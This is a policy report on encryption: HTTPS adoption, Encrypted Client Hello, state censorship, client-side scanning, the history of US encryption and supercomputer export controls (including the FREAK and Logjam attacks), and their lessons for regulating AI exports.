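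In Google's Chrome browser, HTTPS accounted for around 30 to 45 per cent of page visits in 2015 and 95 to 99 per cent by about 2020 (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, *HTTPS by default*, 2025). On desktop computers, it passed half in 2016 (Google, 2016). The share has barely moved since 2020. *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026), which relays data from the hosting and security company Cloudflare, puts HTTPS at 98.9 per cent of requests by people and 95.1 per cent of requests when automated programs are included.

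Firefox's figures are lower. ISRG (2025), the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, uses them to show that the encrypted share rose from below 30 per cent to about 80 per cent worldwide, and close to 95 per cent in the United States. Some of the remaining unencrypted traffic never reaches an internet provider's inspection box. Thompson and colleagues found that the largest source of it was private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. When they left these out, the encrypted share on Linux computers rose from 84 to nearly 97 per cent.

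The usual explanation for the rise in encryption begins in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. Engineers already knew that an agency could tap internet cables, but Farzaneh Badii recalls in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell et al.) that many had assumed it would cost too much to do routinely and on a large scale.

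The IETF, the internet's standards body, responded in May 2014 with RFC 7258, a short policy statement titled *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014). It defines pervasive monitoring as indiscriminate, very large-scale surveillance, and commits the IETF to designing protocols that make it much more expensive or infeasible. It uses "attack" in a technical sense, for anything that subverts what the communicating parties intended without their agreement. The motive makes no difference, because a government agency, an advertiser and a criminal would all use the same techniques, so a protocol that keeps out the criminal also keeps out the others.

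This argument rules out building an opening into a protocol, even for well-meaning overseers such as regulators. But Farrell and Tschofenig accepted that spam filters need to see messages, and wrote that making networks unmanageable for their operators was "not an acceptable outcome". They also admitted that the IETF cannot control whether anyone uses its standards.

Let's Encrypt made the standards easy to use. A website needs a certificate to offer HTTPS, and owners previously had to buy one, generally, and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt gave certificates away and automated the work. It issued its first certificate in September 2015 and its millionth the following March, and by late 2025 it was often issuing ten million a day. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) claims that the service played a leading role in the spread of encryption, but does not claim all the credit.

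It is hard to say how much of this was due to Snowden's disclosures. Stephen Farrell, then one of the IETF's security directors, calls the encryption in TLS 1.3 "a fairly direct result" of them and treats Let's Encrypt as part of the same response. But ISRG, the organization that runs Let's Encrypt, was incorporated in May 2013, a month before the first Snowden story, so its founders must have had other reasons. Badii's more cautious view, that the disclosures sped up changes that were already possible, fits the dates better. Browser companies also pushed hard for HTTPS. Chrome has labelled all plain HTTP sites "Not secure" since 2018, and Google planned for Chrome to ask users' permission, starting in October 2026, before first opening any public site without HTTPS.

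### Encrypted Client Hello in 2026

The IETF published ECH as a Proposed Standard in March 2026, after nearly eight years of work. Chrome, Firefox and Edge support it, while Safari has it switched off by default. Few websites support it. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, found ECH on 1.1 million of 13.4 million domains, or 8.2 per cent, in February 2025. Cloudflare ran 99.99 per cent of the domains with ECH.

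About one in five Firefox users made at least one Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) connection a day between April and September 2025. But the traffic that Hajda and colleagues counted included only about 180 million real ECH handshakes a day, compared with more than 60 billion in which the browser had included a dummy. Browsers send dummies so that a network can't block ECH simply by blocking every message that contains it.

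The protection is also incomplete. In a test of 150,778 domains that offered ECH, Hajda and colleagues found that the first connection hid the site's name 97 per cent of the time. But nearly every page then loaded adverts, trackers or other material from at least one server whose name was visible. Those server names don't directly reveal which site the person visited, but they could help an observer infer it.

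Wider use depends on server software. OpenSSL (2026), whose encryption library runs on most web servers, announced support in March, and NGINX, a popular web server, has also added it. Ristić (2026), in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, expects the new OpenSSL to take some years to reach ordinary servers. So in 2026 an inspection box can still read the site's name on the great majority of connections, though it can't read the page.

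Some network operators want website names to stay visible in traffic. Companies use the names to block malicious sites and monitor their staff, and schools use them to filter what children see. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) describes how encrypting the names affects operators and policy. Its authors include staff of Broadcom, which sells network security products, and of the UK Safer Internet Centre. A company that owns its employees' computers can change their settings, so it has less to lose than a provider that owns only the network.

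### How inspection boxes delayed TLS 1.3

Inspection boxes also hindered the new protocols. By late 2017 Cloudflare's servers had supported TLS 1.3 for more than a year, but no major browser had turned it on by default. In *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, Sullivan attributes most of the delay to equipment that monitored traffic in companies and mobile networks.

Chrome and Firefox had tested TLS 1.3 on some of their users in February 2017. Chrome's attempts to connect to Gmail succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time with TLS 1.2 but only 92.3 per cent with TLS 1.3. Some boxes had been built for handshakes that always contained certain fields, which TLS 1.3 had dropped as useless. These boxes mishandled the new messages, and the connections failed. Browser companies did not want to release an update that caused six more failures in every hundred connections.

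The engineers solved the problem by restoring fields that TLS 1.3 didn't need, so that its handshake looked like an older version's. Chrome and Firefox then turned on TLS 1.3 in 2018, and its share of Cloudflare's connections rose from 0.06 per cent in December 2017 to between 5 and 6 per cent.

Sullivan only partly blames the manufacturers, because the handshake had kept the same form for about twenty years and they had built for the traffic they saw. Engineers call this "ossification", and browsers now send random values in some fields to discourage it. The delay was an accident, but any rule requiring inspection equipment would risk a similar one, because each box has to understand the protocols passing through it and somebody has to update every box before those protocols can change.

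### How China and Russia kept control

China and Russia responded to encryption mainly by blocking what their equipment couldn't read. Blocking works best for a state that controls the equipment. State-owned carriers run China's links to the rest of the internet through a small number of gateways.

In 2020 China began to block an early version of ECH outright, when few websites depended on it. It later targeted traffic that was encrypted from the first byte, with no readable handshake. Mingshi Wu and colleagues found in a 2023 study, cited in *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025), that the filter let through connections resembling a familiar protocol and blocked many that looked like random data. They estimated that applying this rule to all traffic would wrongly block about 0.6 per cent of ordinary connections. China seems to have limited the damage by applying the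 rule only to certain foreign data centres and to a sample of connections.

It has been similarly careful with the final version of ECH. Hajda and colleagues report that China and Iran appear to interfere with encrypted DNS and leave ECH itself alone, probably to avoid breaking ordinary traffic. Without the DNS record, a browser has no key to encrypt the site's name, so it sends the name in plain text. But the Chinese filter can also be much blunter. On 20 August 2025, the monitoring group Great Firewall Report recorded it breaking every connection between China and the outside world on the standard HTTPS port for 74 minutes. It is not known whether this was a test or a mistake.

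Russia started with much less control over its networks. In 2018 it tried to block the messaging app Telegram by its numerical addresses, and cut off millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google. Unrelated businesses lost service while Telegram kept working. A law passed the next year required internet providers to install inspection boxes that the state regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls remotely. Their first big test came in March 2021, when the regulator slowed down Twitter. The boxes slowed every site whose name contained Twitter's short address, "t.co", including microsoft.com and reddit.com.

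The system has since become more capable. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in December 2021 Russian providers began to block Tor, a network that conceals which sites its users visit, and that Russia later blocked social media and independent news after invading Ukraine. Russia also blocks ECH connections that carry Cloudflare's shared outer name. More than a million domains have used that name, so the block affects them all unless their owners switch ECH off, as Roskomnadzor has advised.

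Russians have lost services they used every day, many of which had nothing to do with politics. In June 2025 Cloudflare reported that Russian providers were letting through only the first 16 kilobytes of downloads from the sites it serves, too little to load most modern web pages. That August Roskomnadzor restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, while the government promoted a state-backed messenger called Max.

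Democracies have run into the same problem on a smaller scale. Spanish courts have let the football league order blocks against pirate streams, and Ristić notes that large parts of Cloudflare's network stop working in Spain whenever a match is on. Many sites share each Cloudflare address, so a provider that blocks one address blocks every site that uses it.

Encryption has therefore made state control of networks cruder but has not ended it. A filter that could once block a single page now has to block a whole site, or everything a hosting company serves. China can tolerate this more easily than most countries because it has large domestic replacements for the foreign services it blocks. It can also require the companies that run them to hand over messages, which gives it much of what it can't read in transit.

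### Moving inspection onto the phone

If a message can't be read in transit, a government can try to have it checked on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. This is called client-side scanning. In its simplest form, an app computes a short fingerprint of each picture and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. It reports a match and sends everything else as usual.

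Apple announced a system of this kind in August 2021 for photos that users upload to iCloud. Within weeks, researchers had produced innocent-looking images with the same fingerprints as unrelated ones, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

The European Commission proposed a much broader law in May 2022. It would have let authorities order messaging services to look for known and new child abuse images and for adults grooming children, with no exemption for end-to-end encryption. A service that couldn't read its customers' messages would in practice have had to scan on their phones. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states argued for two more years, then settled in November 2025 on a position that dropped compulsory scanning and let companies keep scanning voluntarily.

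Supporters of client-side scanning have a serious case. Most reports of child abuse images come from companies that scan material they can read, and end-to-end encryption stops them from reading it. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued in 2022 that client-side scanning could protect children without giving up encryption if designers built in the right safeguards.

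Most security researchers who have written about it disagree. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), fourteen of them, including Bellovin, Blaze and Landau, argued that a phone that can search for one kind of picture can search for anything else a government adds to the list, and that users could not check the list. They also warned that attackers could exploit the scanner, as intruders had exploited wiretap systems in telephone networks.

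Scanning software also makes mistakes, particularly when it has to judge new images or conversations. If a service carried a billion pictures a day and its scanner wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would report 100,000 innocent pictures daily. Offenders could also move to an app that doesn't scan. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has said that Signal would leave the European market rather than build such a system.

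## Why were export controls on encryption abandoned?

The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about fifty years and gave up most of the restrictions in January 2000. People could copy encryption software freely from the early 1990s, yet the controls lasted most of another decade. They ended when American companies needed strong encryption to do business on the internet and had enough support in Congress to get it. By then the controls had kept weak encryption in ordinary products for years, and some of that weak encryption was still putting websites at risk in 2015.

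### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments or armies, so the United States regulated it as a weapon. The NSA advised on what could leave the country. The standard short history is *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000). Whitfield Diffie was one of the inventors of modern cryptography, and both authors worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules.

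Encryption stopped being a military speciality in the 1970s. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. Academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. The government first tried to restrain the research. An NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break the export laws, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The university's lawyers looked into it and the talk went ahead. The NSA ended up with a voluntary scheme for authors to send it their papers for comment.

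Congress never restricted the use of encryption inside the country, which left export controls as the government's means of limiting it. A company that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad needed a State Department licence, which meant naming the customer and waiting weeks or months. The department could refuse even if the customer could buy something just as good elsewhere, and no court could review the decision. It also claimed control over products that contained no encryption but were designed so that users could add it. Banks got easier terms, as did products that only checked passwords or detected tampering.

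In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Companies could export mass-market programs after a quick review if the programs used one of two RSA ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. *Export Controls* (1996), the Research Council's chapter on the rules, reports that the council's committee could find no specific analysis behind the 40-bit limit, which was most likely a political compromise.

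Diffie and Landau doubt that the 40-bit limit pleased either side. A 40-bit key was too weak to protect a company's plans for long. But an agency listening to foreign traffic has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message, and even weak encryption makes that decision harder if enough people use it.

### How a 40-bit limit wears out

An encryption key is a string of 0s and 1s, called bits. If the cipher has no flaw to exploit, an eavesdropper has to try keys one by one until the message makes sense. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the search. At *r* keys a second, trying them all takes 2ⁿ ÷ *r* seconds, and finding the right one takes half that long on average.

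In July 1998 EFF showed how fast such a search could be. For less than $250,000, it had built a machine solely to find DES keys, which are 56 bits long. EFF gave the machine's speed as 88 billion keys a second. Rambus, a chip company that later bought one of the firms behind the design, puts it at more than 92 billion. The table uses 90 billion for all key lengths.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
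|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 trillion trillion | 426,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

The machine won a public contest by breaking a DES message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys. Six months later, a worldwide team whose computers included the same machine broke another DES message in under 23 hours, searching 240 billion keys a second (EFF, 1999).

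The 40-bit limit had looked weak for some time. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days. The following January a student at MIT did the same on a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested 830,000 keys a second. EFF's machine cost three times as much and ran more than 100,000 times faster, mainly because its designers had made chips specifically for testing keys.

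Ordinary progress in computing would have made the limit untenable anyway, though more slowly. Suppose the computing speed a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. A 40-bit key then loses the equivalent of one bit of security every 18 months, and after 15 years, searching for it costs about a thousandth of what it did. Raising the limit to 56 bits offsets 24 years of this progress, but regulators would have to keep raising it as long as computers improved.

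The 40-bit limit is an example of proxy drift. Key length remained easy to measure, but a 40-bit key gave less protection every year, so the unchanged limit held exporters to weaker and weaker security. Their customers, meanwhile, could see that a 128-bit product cost hardly any more to build or run.

### The weak version at home

Americans could legally use any encryption, but most got the weaker export version. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops but offered only a 40-bit version for download, because foreigners could download it too. The download was easier to get, so far more Americans used it. Microsoft shipped one version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module that buyers could replace, and the Research Council expected that many would not replace it.

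Companies had good reasons for making only one version. About half of their sales were abroad, and two versions would have had to work together, with separate marketing and support for each. If the American version was stronger, foreign customers would also know they were getting a weaker product.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration used export rules to influence what encryption Americans could buy, counting on companies' reluctance to make separate versions for domestic and foreign sale. Freethink's *Governing AGI*, an essay on regulating AI, treats this domestic effect as something lawmakers failed to foresee, but it looks more deliberate than that.

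### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the rules allowed. Copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated for about three years whether Zimmermann had exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason.

Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the decision to abandon export controls. MIT Press had published the full source code of PGP in a typeface chosen so that a scanner could turn the pages back into a file. The government did not object, presumably because it did not want to argue in court that it could ban a book. In 1998, EFF likewise sold the design of its DES machine only on paper, because putting the same pages online might have been a crime.

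In April 1993 the government announced its own plan for stronger encryption, the Clipper chip, which was meant mainly for telephones and had an 80-bit key. Each chip also had a unique key built in, which the government would split into two halves and leave with two federal agencies. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, police with legal authority to listen could collect both halves and decrypt the calls. Critics saw it as a large step towards Big Brother, according to ACM (1994), the American society of computer scientists.

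Clipper became an official standard in 1994, but hardly anyone bought it. That year Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, found a way for users to keep the strong encryption while making the police's key useless. Foreign buyers objected that the U.S. government would hold the keys.

The administration then tried to get the same result through export licences. In 1995 it proposed easing controls on 64-bit software whose keys were held in escrow. In late 1996 it offered to let companies export DES fairly freely for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which was much the same idea under a new name. It dropped that condition in September 1998 and eased exports of 56-bit products generally. EFF's machine had won its contest two months earlier, and by then customers were asking for 128-bit encryption.

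### The case against the controls

Congress had asked the National Research Council to study the whole policy. In 1996 the council's committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended that companies be able to export DES products easily. Opponents of the controls had expected the committee to side with the government. Thirteen of its sixteen members held security clearances, and the chairman, Kenneth Dam, had been a senior State Department official under Reagan.

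At the end of that year, the president moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Commerce normally has to consider whether foreign companies sell the same product. But State Department staff moved with the work, and the Justice Department gained a say, so exporters expected little to change.

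Officials and critics of the controls argued for years about how much encryption foreigners could already buy. By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, and in late 1997 it found the DES cipher in 281 foreign ones. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, complained that officials first denied that foreign products existed and then, when the surveys proved otherwise, said they were no good.

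The Research Council's committee thought both sides were partly right. It read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious mistakes, such as a British program that accepted a key of one character, but it had no reason to think the equivalent American products were any better. It also cited a government study that had found no foreign maker of general-purpose software with encryption built in. A foreign company could easily buy a separate encryption program, but not yet a foreign rival to Microsoft's or Netscape's products with strong encryption built in. Built-in encryption was the kind most people would use.

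### Is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued the government, arguing that source code was speech and that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment. A federal district court agreed, and in May 1999 so did a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the export rules changed before it could, and the case ended without a final ruling.

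Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the web for a course on computers and the law. He challenged the export rules and lost in the district court. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new ones, issued three months earlier.

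### What finally changed the rules

In 1999 a bill to deregulate encryption exports passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. On 16 September, before the House could vote, the administration announced that it would rewrite the rules itself. This gave the industry most of what it wanted and left the executive branch free to change the rules again.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let companies sell encryption of any key length to private customers almost anywhere after a single technical review. If the bureau had not replied within 30 days, they could ship. Governments could buy widely sold "retail" products, but other sales to them still needed a licence. Anyone could post free source code on the web if they sent the bureau the address. Exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea,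 remained banned.

The NSA also kept some of what it wanted, because equipment for protecting large communications networks, its main targets, did not count as retail. Diffie and Landau call the rule a "clever compromise", though they also describe the government's change of position as a near-complete surrender. In June the European Union freed encryption exports among its members and close partners, and within weeks the United States freed its own exports to those countries.

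Several pressures contributed to the end of the controls, and their effects are hard to separate. The most popular explanation is that encryption software could be copied for free, but the controls remained after PGP began circulating in 1991. The Research Council guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download such software. Few of them used it much, because running a separate program was a nuisance. Free copying meant that a determined person could always get strong encryption, but the government could accept that as long as most people didn't have it.

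The courts probably mattered less than their prominence in the story suggests. No appeals court decision against the licensing of source code took full effect, and the Junger ruling came after the government had relaxed the controls. But a Supreme Court defeat would have harmed the government much more than changing the rules, so the risk of one was a reason to change them.

The growth of electronic commerce seems to have been decisive. In 1992 banks were the main private customers for encryption, and they were exempt. By 1999 every shop on the web needed encryption to take a card number, and the companies that supplied it were losing foreign sales or feared they soon would. These companies had enough money and allies to get a bill through five committees. Vice-President Al Gore, who announced the change, was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Foreign competition made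 the companies' complaint more convincing, especially after European governments learned how much of their traffic the Americans were intercepting.

The government had also weakened its own case. In public, it preferred to talk about terrorists and drug dealers rather than spying on friendly countries, so its proposals came to focus on giving police access to individual suspects' messages under a court order. Diffie and Landau think this made the intelligence agencies lose interest, because they wanted to search foreign traffic in bulk. The armed forces hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and needed it to be secure.

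### Did the controls work?

Officials who ran the policy could reasonably call it a success. Senior intelligence officials told the Research Council's committee that encryption would eventually spread whatever they did. The export controls were meant to delay that, and the committee agreed that they had slowed the use of encryption around the world. Diffie and Landau, who wanted the controls gone, say the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. It probably kept strong encryption from becoming the default in mass-market software for most of the 1990s, when the NSA could read a great deal.

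It is harder to say how much of the delay the rules caused. The committee pointed out that few people used encryption even inside the United States, where it was legal, and attributed this to a mix of export controls and lack of interest. The later history of the web supports lack of interest as a cause, since more than half of page visits in Chrome were still unencrypted in 2015, fifteen years after the rules changed.

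Some of the controls are still in force. American exporters must classify their encryption, and many send the Commerce Department yearly lists of products or twice-yearly reports of sales. In 2021 the department stopped requiring notice of most published encryption source code. Licensing once limited what people could buy, but it has largely become paperwork from which the government learns who is selling what.

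### FREAK and Logjam

Engineers wrote the early versions of TLS and its predecessor, SSL, while the export rules were in force, and gave both deliberately weak "export" options so that American servers could talk to foreign browsers. These options used public keys of at most 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above to give the same protection. After 2000 nobody needed the export options, but many servers kept offering them because removing old settings can cut off old customers.

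In March 2015 researchers announced an attack they called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to make it seem to ask for export encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit key, and bugs in Safari, Internet Explorer and several other browsers led them to accept the key when they should have refused it. According to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), working out the private half of the key cost about $100 in rented computing. The attacker could then read or change whatever passed between the browser and the website.

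Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that still accepted the export option. On the day of the announcement, 36.7 per cent of servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted it. A week later 6.5 per cent did, including those of the US Senate and the federal government's jobs service. A year later, Adrian found that the figure was 1.8 per cent.

Logjam followed in May. It used a similar trick on Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key, in which both sides start from a large prime number. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, trace the attack to a flaw in TLS itself, which meant that fixing the browsers' bugs was not enough. About 92 per cent of the vulnerable sites used one of two 512-bit primes. After a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break a connection in about 70 seconds. Of the million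 most popular web domains, 8.4 per cent of those with HTTPS were vulnerable, as were 3.4 per cent of all servers with trusted certificates. Browser makers responded by refusing such short primes.

These figures count vulnerable servers and don't measure how often anyone attacked them. Still, a 1990s rule meant to weaken foreigners' encryption left Americans exposed twenty years later. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers designed the protocol.

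### How far does the comparison with AI go?

In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked the public whether it should control exports of AI techniques such as neural networks, and the encryption controls have been a standard warning in that debate since. *Sovereign by necessity?* repeats the warning in 2026. Export controls work poorly on software that people can copy for almost nothing, such as open-weight models. The paper adds that experts take their knowledge with them when they move to another country.

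Once a developer has published a model's weights, the government cannot recall them through export licensing, just as the State Department could not recall PGP. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded that May, controlled exports of closed models' weights but exempted published weights. The 2000 encryption rule had made a similar allowance for published source code.

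AI models also share encryption's other problem, which is that the dangerous version looks like the ordinary one. A cipher good enough for a bank's transfers is good enough for military secrets. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the equivalent point about AI, which uses the same software and hardware components as other computing.

The comparison is much weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer can refuse a customer or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when an American order covered foreign users and the company could not quickly tell them from the rest. Nobody had that control over a copy of PGP once it was on a user's disk. Khlaaf and colleagues object that keeping weights secret achieves little, because an attacker can extract a good deal from a model just by querying it. This does weaken the protection, but the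 attacker has to go through the developer's service, and the developer may notice.

Hardware is the other large difference between encryption and AI. In 1995, a competent programmer could read a published cipher and have it running on a home computer within days. Reading a paper about a leading AI model isn't enough to reproduce it, because training one takes enormous numbers of scarce chips, and two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power for such work. Even running a copy can be expensive. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, or about two million of the floppy disks that once carried PGP, and running the model would still require a rack of costly machines.

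## What happened when computers were controlled by their speed?

Computers are harder to copy than encryption software, and the United States has controlled their export since the late 1940s. During the Cold War the controls kept most of the fastest machines away from rival countries. In 1991 the government began to define a supercomputer by its calculating speed alone, which makes these rules the closest precedent for today's limits on AI chips and training compute. Ordinary computers improved so quickly in the 1990s that the government kept having to raise the limit, and by 2000 people could exceed it by linking computers that were each below it.

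### From a list of machines to a number

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate what they sold to the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed the US government's approval, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study the government commissioned while reviewing the policy. Requiring approval became impractical for personal computers because manufacturers in many countries were producing millions of them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department dropped this requirement for models such as the IBM PC-XT.

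The fastest machines stayed under tight control. Japan had become a serious competitor in making them, so in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to jointly restrict them, at first through a list of ten or so named models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Buyers in many countries could get a machine above the limit only by accepting safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance or software that audited its use.

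An MTOPS rating starts with *R*, the number of operations, in millions, that a processor could finish in a second if nothing held it up. The formula adjusts this for *w*, the length in bits of the numbers the processor works on:

rating = *R* × (1/3 + *w*/96)

The adjustment is 1 for a 64-bit processor and two-thirds for a 32-bit one, so at 300 million operations a second, the 64-bit processor would score 300 MTOPS and the 32-bit one 200. Extra processors in the same machine add a little less than their full rating. One processor of a Cray C90 supercomputer scored 1,437 MTOPS, and sixteen scored 21,125.

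CoCom's members wanted a measure that officials could calculate from the hardware alone and apply to any design. Timing a real program would have been a better measure of a computer's usefulness, but the result would have depended on the program. But MTOPS left out memory and gave little weight to how fast processors exchange data, which can matter as much as calculating speed.

### How often the limit moved

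In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licences, while tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel, and had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. The table shows the general supercomputer limit before 1996 and the tier 3 limits from then on. Each date is when the change was announced or the rule was issued, and some changes took effect later.

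| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Ordinary machines at about that time (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Sun workstation: 21 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Workstation with a DEC Alpha chip, 1995: 172 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Most powerful machine too common to control: 4,800 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Single chips nearing 2,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | Single chips above 2,000 |
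| August 2000 | 28,000 | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000–4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Newest mass-market chip: about 6,100 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | New desktop computers, 2004: 6,000–12,000 |

Between 1991 and 2002 the limit doubled about every 13 months on average. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which the main panel did not count among its findings, described fixed supercomputer limits as already obsolete and proposed indexing them. The government instead revised the limit by hand, increasingly based on what manufacturers expected to sell. In August 2000 it chose 28,000 because manufacturers expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year.

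Officials had little military basis for choosing a speed limit. In explaining the 1999 change, the Commerce Department bureau now called the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that the security agencies had found "no definitive line" between speeds that were useful to an army and those that were not. The bureau raised the limits because machines of up to 6,500 MTOPS had become too widely available to control.

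### The Power Mac G4 and the waiting period

Under the 1996 rules, exporters had to work out for themselves whether a tier 3 customer was military. In 1997 several fast computers went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. (GAO is the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, since renamed the Government Accountability Office.)

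Late that year, Congress responded by requiring anyone planning to send a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country to notify the Commerce Department first. The exporter needed a licence if the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days. The president could raise this notification level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days, but could change the licence limits in the table without the wait.

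President Clinton moved to raise the notification level to 6,500 in July 1999, but the change could not take effect until January 2000. Between those dates, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer. Even the slowest model, at 400 MHz, exceeded the old level, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*.

At the G4's launch, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, said that "we are prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide", according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*. An advertisement showed tanks surrounding the computer. Jobs was exaggerating, since most civilian buyers in tier 3 countries could have bought a G4 after the notice period if no department objected. But the law did treat a home computer as a possible weapons tool for about four months, because Congress had made the speed threshold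 slow to change. In 2000, Congress cut the wait for threshold changes to 60 days.

### A test for a workable limit

Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether any limit could work. They looked for the most powerful computer that was too common to control and the least powerful one that could do a dangerous job. A workable limit has to fall between the two. If it's lower, the government is trying to control machines that buyers can get anyway, and if it's higher, the government is letting dangerous ones through.

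The study judged which computers were too common to control by considering their size, price, age and number, whether dealers sold them, and how easily owners could upgrade them. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor machine for $128,000, and customers could later add processors themselves until they had the equivalent of its $1.2 million model. The company might know where every machine was without knowing how many processors each one had. The study assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they went on sale.

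Military weather forecasting shows how the test works. A workstation rated at about 200 MTOPS could run a global forecast at 120-kilometre resolution, but forecasts for military operations, at 45-kilometre resolution, needed more than 10,000 MTOPS.

| Year | Most powerful uncontrollable machine (MTOPS) | Needed for a 45 km forecast (MTOPS) | Room for a limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 10,000 | 5,800 |
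| 1997 | 7,600 | 10,000 | 2,400 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | 10,000 | None |

If growth was steady between the last two rows, the gap closed in 1998. It would have closed about a year sooner if machines became uncontrollable one year after launch, which Goodman and colleagues thought possible for some models. Better programs could also reduce the computing power a forecast needed.

New uses that need faster computers can create a case for a higher limit. According to the study, ten-day weather forecasts at 5-kilometre resolution would need well over 100,000 MTOPS. But a use justifies a limit only if it is dangerous and a rival country could carry it out, and several of the traditional reasons for the controls failed that test. American scientists had designed the first nuclear weapons with mechanical calculators. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189 MTOPS mainframe, and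 its engineers estimated that a 0.8 MTOPS machine would have been just enough. The strongest remaining cases were problems such as modelling submarine noise.

The 1996 limits only partly followed the study. The civilian limit of 7,000 was within the workable range, but the military limit of 2,000 was less than half the speed the study considered uncontrollable. A follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It reported that it was becoming harder to name uses that were extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue, and that a limit could seriously hold back.

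### Linking ordinary computers

The test compared single machines, but buyers could connect several ordinary computers over a network and divide a problem among them, which is called clustering. Each computer could be legal to export, and the software to coordinate them was free on the internet. In this report's terms, clustering is a form of substitution.

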